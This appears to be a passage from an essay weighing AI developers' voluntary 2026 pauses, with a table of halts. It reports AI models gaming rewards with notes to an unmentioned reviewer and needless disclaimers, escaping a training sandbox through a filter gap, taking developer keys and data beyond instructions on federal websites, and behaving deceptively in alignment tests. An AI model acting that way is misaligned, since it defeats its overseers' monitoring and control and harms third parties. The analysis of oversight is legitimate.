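Part of this slowdown followed a rule OpenAI had set for itself. On 7 August it decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the policy committed OpenAI to a pause. A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment in February, so OpenAI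 deserves some credit for following this one when it became expensive.

Anthropic's models had also entered real computer systems without permission during security tests. In mid-August, the company said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. The two statements are compatible because the rest of the training had continued.

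The same post describes the case closest to destroying an asset. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was finding ways to earn rewards without doing what its trainers wanted. It was writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. The loss was deliberate but small, and no harm was under way outside the company.

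In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use. It does not say why, but it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them, which gives reviewers an obvious reason to prefer to treat a warning as a false alarm and let work continue.

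### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human team stepped in 3 minutes later. The team ended the run after two and a half hours. These times come from OpenAI's technical report, as cited in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026).

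OpenAI announced a rule in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, so the long delay may not have been due to hesitation. If so, the staff were in much the same position as the crews trying to vent Unit 1, who had their orders but could not open the valves.

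Five days later, on Friday 25 September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its latest models and any use of them with tools. The pause came hours after the company disclosed a different set of incidents, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Over the summer, agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. Some found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The department and the commission reported no harm.

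TechSpot instead links the pause to the escape on 20 September. If that is right, OpenAI took five days to go from stopping one run to stopping them all. It considered the escape less serious than the earlier incidents, so it may have spent those days finding out what had happened. It may also have spent them arguing about the cost, but no public evidence settles how it used the time.

No government ordered OpenAI's pause. That week President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company later restarted reinforcement learning after cutting off internet access for the training of its most advanced models.

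### A model held back and a training run postponed

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It had planned to launch the model in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

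OpenAI gave up the sales that Astra would have brought in, but only for a short time, because the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Several researchers commented on the halt in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, because outsiders cannot see how the company reached it.

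In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted this latest delay. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

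The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 8 to 12 hours per week of delay. One would expect a small effect when one company delays one run while its researchers keep working and its competitors don't stop. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be far off, but even if it were five times too low, the delay would postpone those capabilities by about two weeks at most.

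A delay can still be useful beyond postponing the work, depending on how the company uses the time. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the summer's pauses a good first step, but said that companies needed to use the time to build serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

### Whether the halts show willingness or low cost

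| Halt in 2026 | Trigger | Who decided | What they gave up | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview training, February | Model gaming its rewards | Anthropic | Three days of training | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Report of a jailbreak | US Commerce Department | Sales of two models for up to 19 days | Yes |
| OpenAI training, July and August | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's abilities | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run | Mostly, by late September |
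| Anthropic training, August | Unauthorised access during tests | Anthropic | Several weeks of riskier training | Mostly, by 31 August |
| OpenAI training, September | Escape from a training environment; conduct on federal websites | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its latest models | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI | Sales until the next model | A successor came out in November |
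| Anthropic pretraining, November | No incident | Anthropic | At least six weeks | No; planned for January |

Developers halted systems six times in ten months without a government order, which supports the view that they are willing to make sacrifices. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused while they were preparing to sell shares to the public and while customers could switch to a more capable rival. OpenAI held back a finished model weeks before its planned launch. Anthropic's November delay is especially hard to explain as damage control, since nothing had gone wrong.

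A sceptic could argue that these halts cost the developers little. They kept their models' weights and went on selling their existing products, so they lost far less than the roughly $137 million a day that a full halt could cost OpenAI. They may also have gained from the halts. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety, and a company about to sell shares would want to reassure investors after a break-in. But publicity is unlikely to be the whole motive, because Anthropic kept its summer pause quiet for weeks.

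Most of the voluntary halts also came after something had gone wrong. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote that next time the industry should slow down before "any absurd loss of control events".

Lasting safeguards may be better evidence than pauses that a company is willing to make sacrifices, because a company that keeps them in place gives up more than one that stops for two weeks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Over a year, the extra computing equals 73 days of that work, compared with a pause of 14 days. The comparison is loose because the monitoring and the pause cover different activities.

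Developers' voluntary halts don't show whether they would make large sacrifices, because a company willing to make only small ones would also have paused. The June withdrawal, which Anthropic resisted, comes closer to testing this. But Anthropic had good reason to think the alarm was false, so its resistance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a danger it believed was real.

Nobody has yet had to make the harder decision of whether to destroy a model, because switching off or restricting the system was enough each time. The lack of such a case therefore does not show that developers would refuse.

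Public evidence probably makes developers look more willing to stop systems than they are. Accident inquiries mostly record delays that ended badly, whereas companies choose which of their pauses to announce. If managers considered and rejected a pause and no harm followed, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

Developers also have a safety argument for not stopping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against other AI, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). If he is right, a long pause would reduce safety as well as cost money. However, a manager who wanted to protect revenue could make the same argument.
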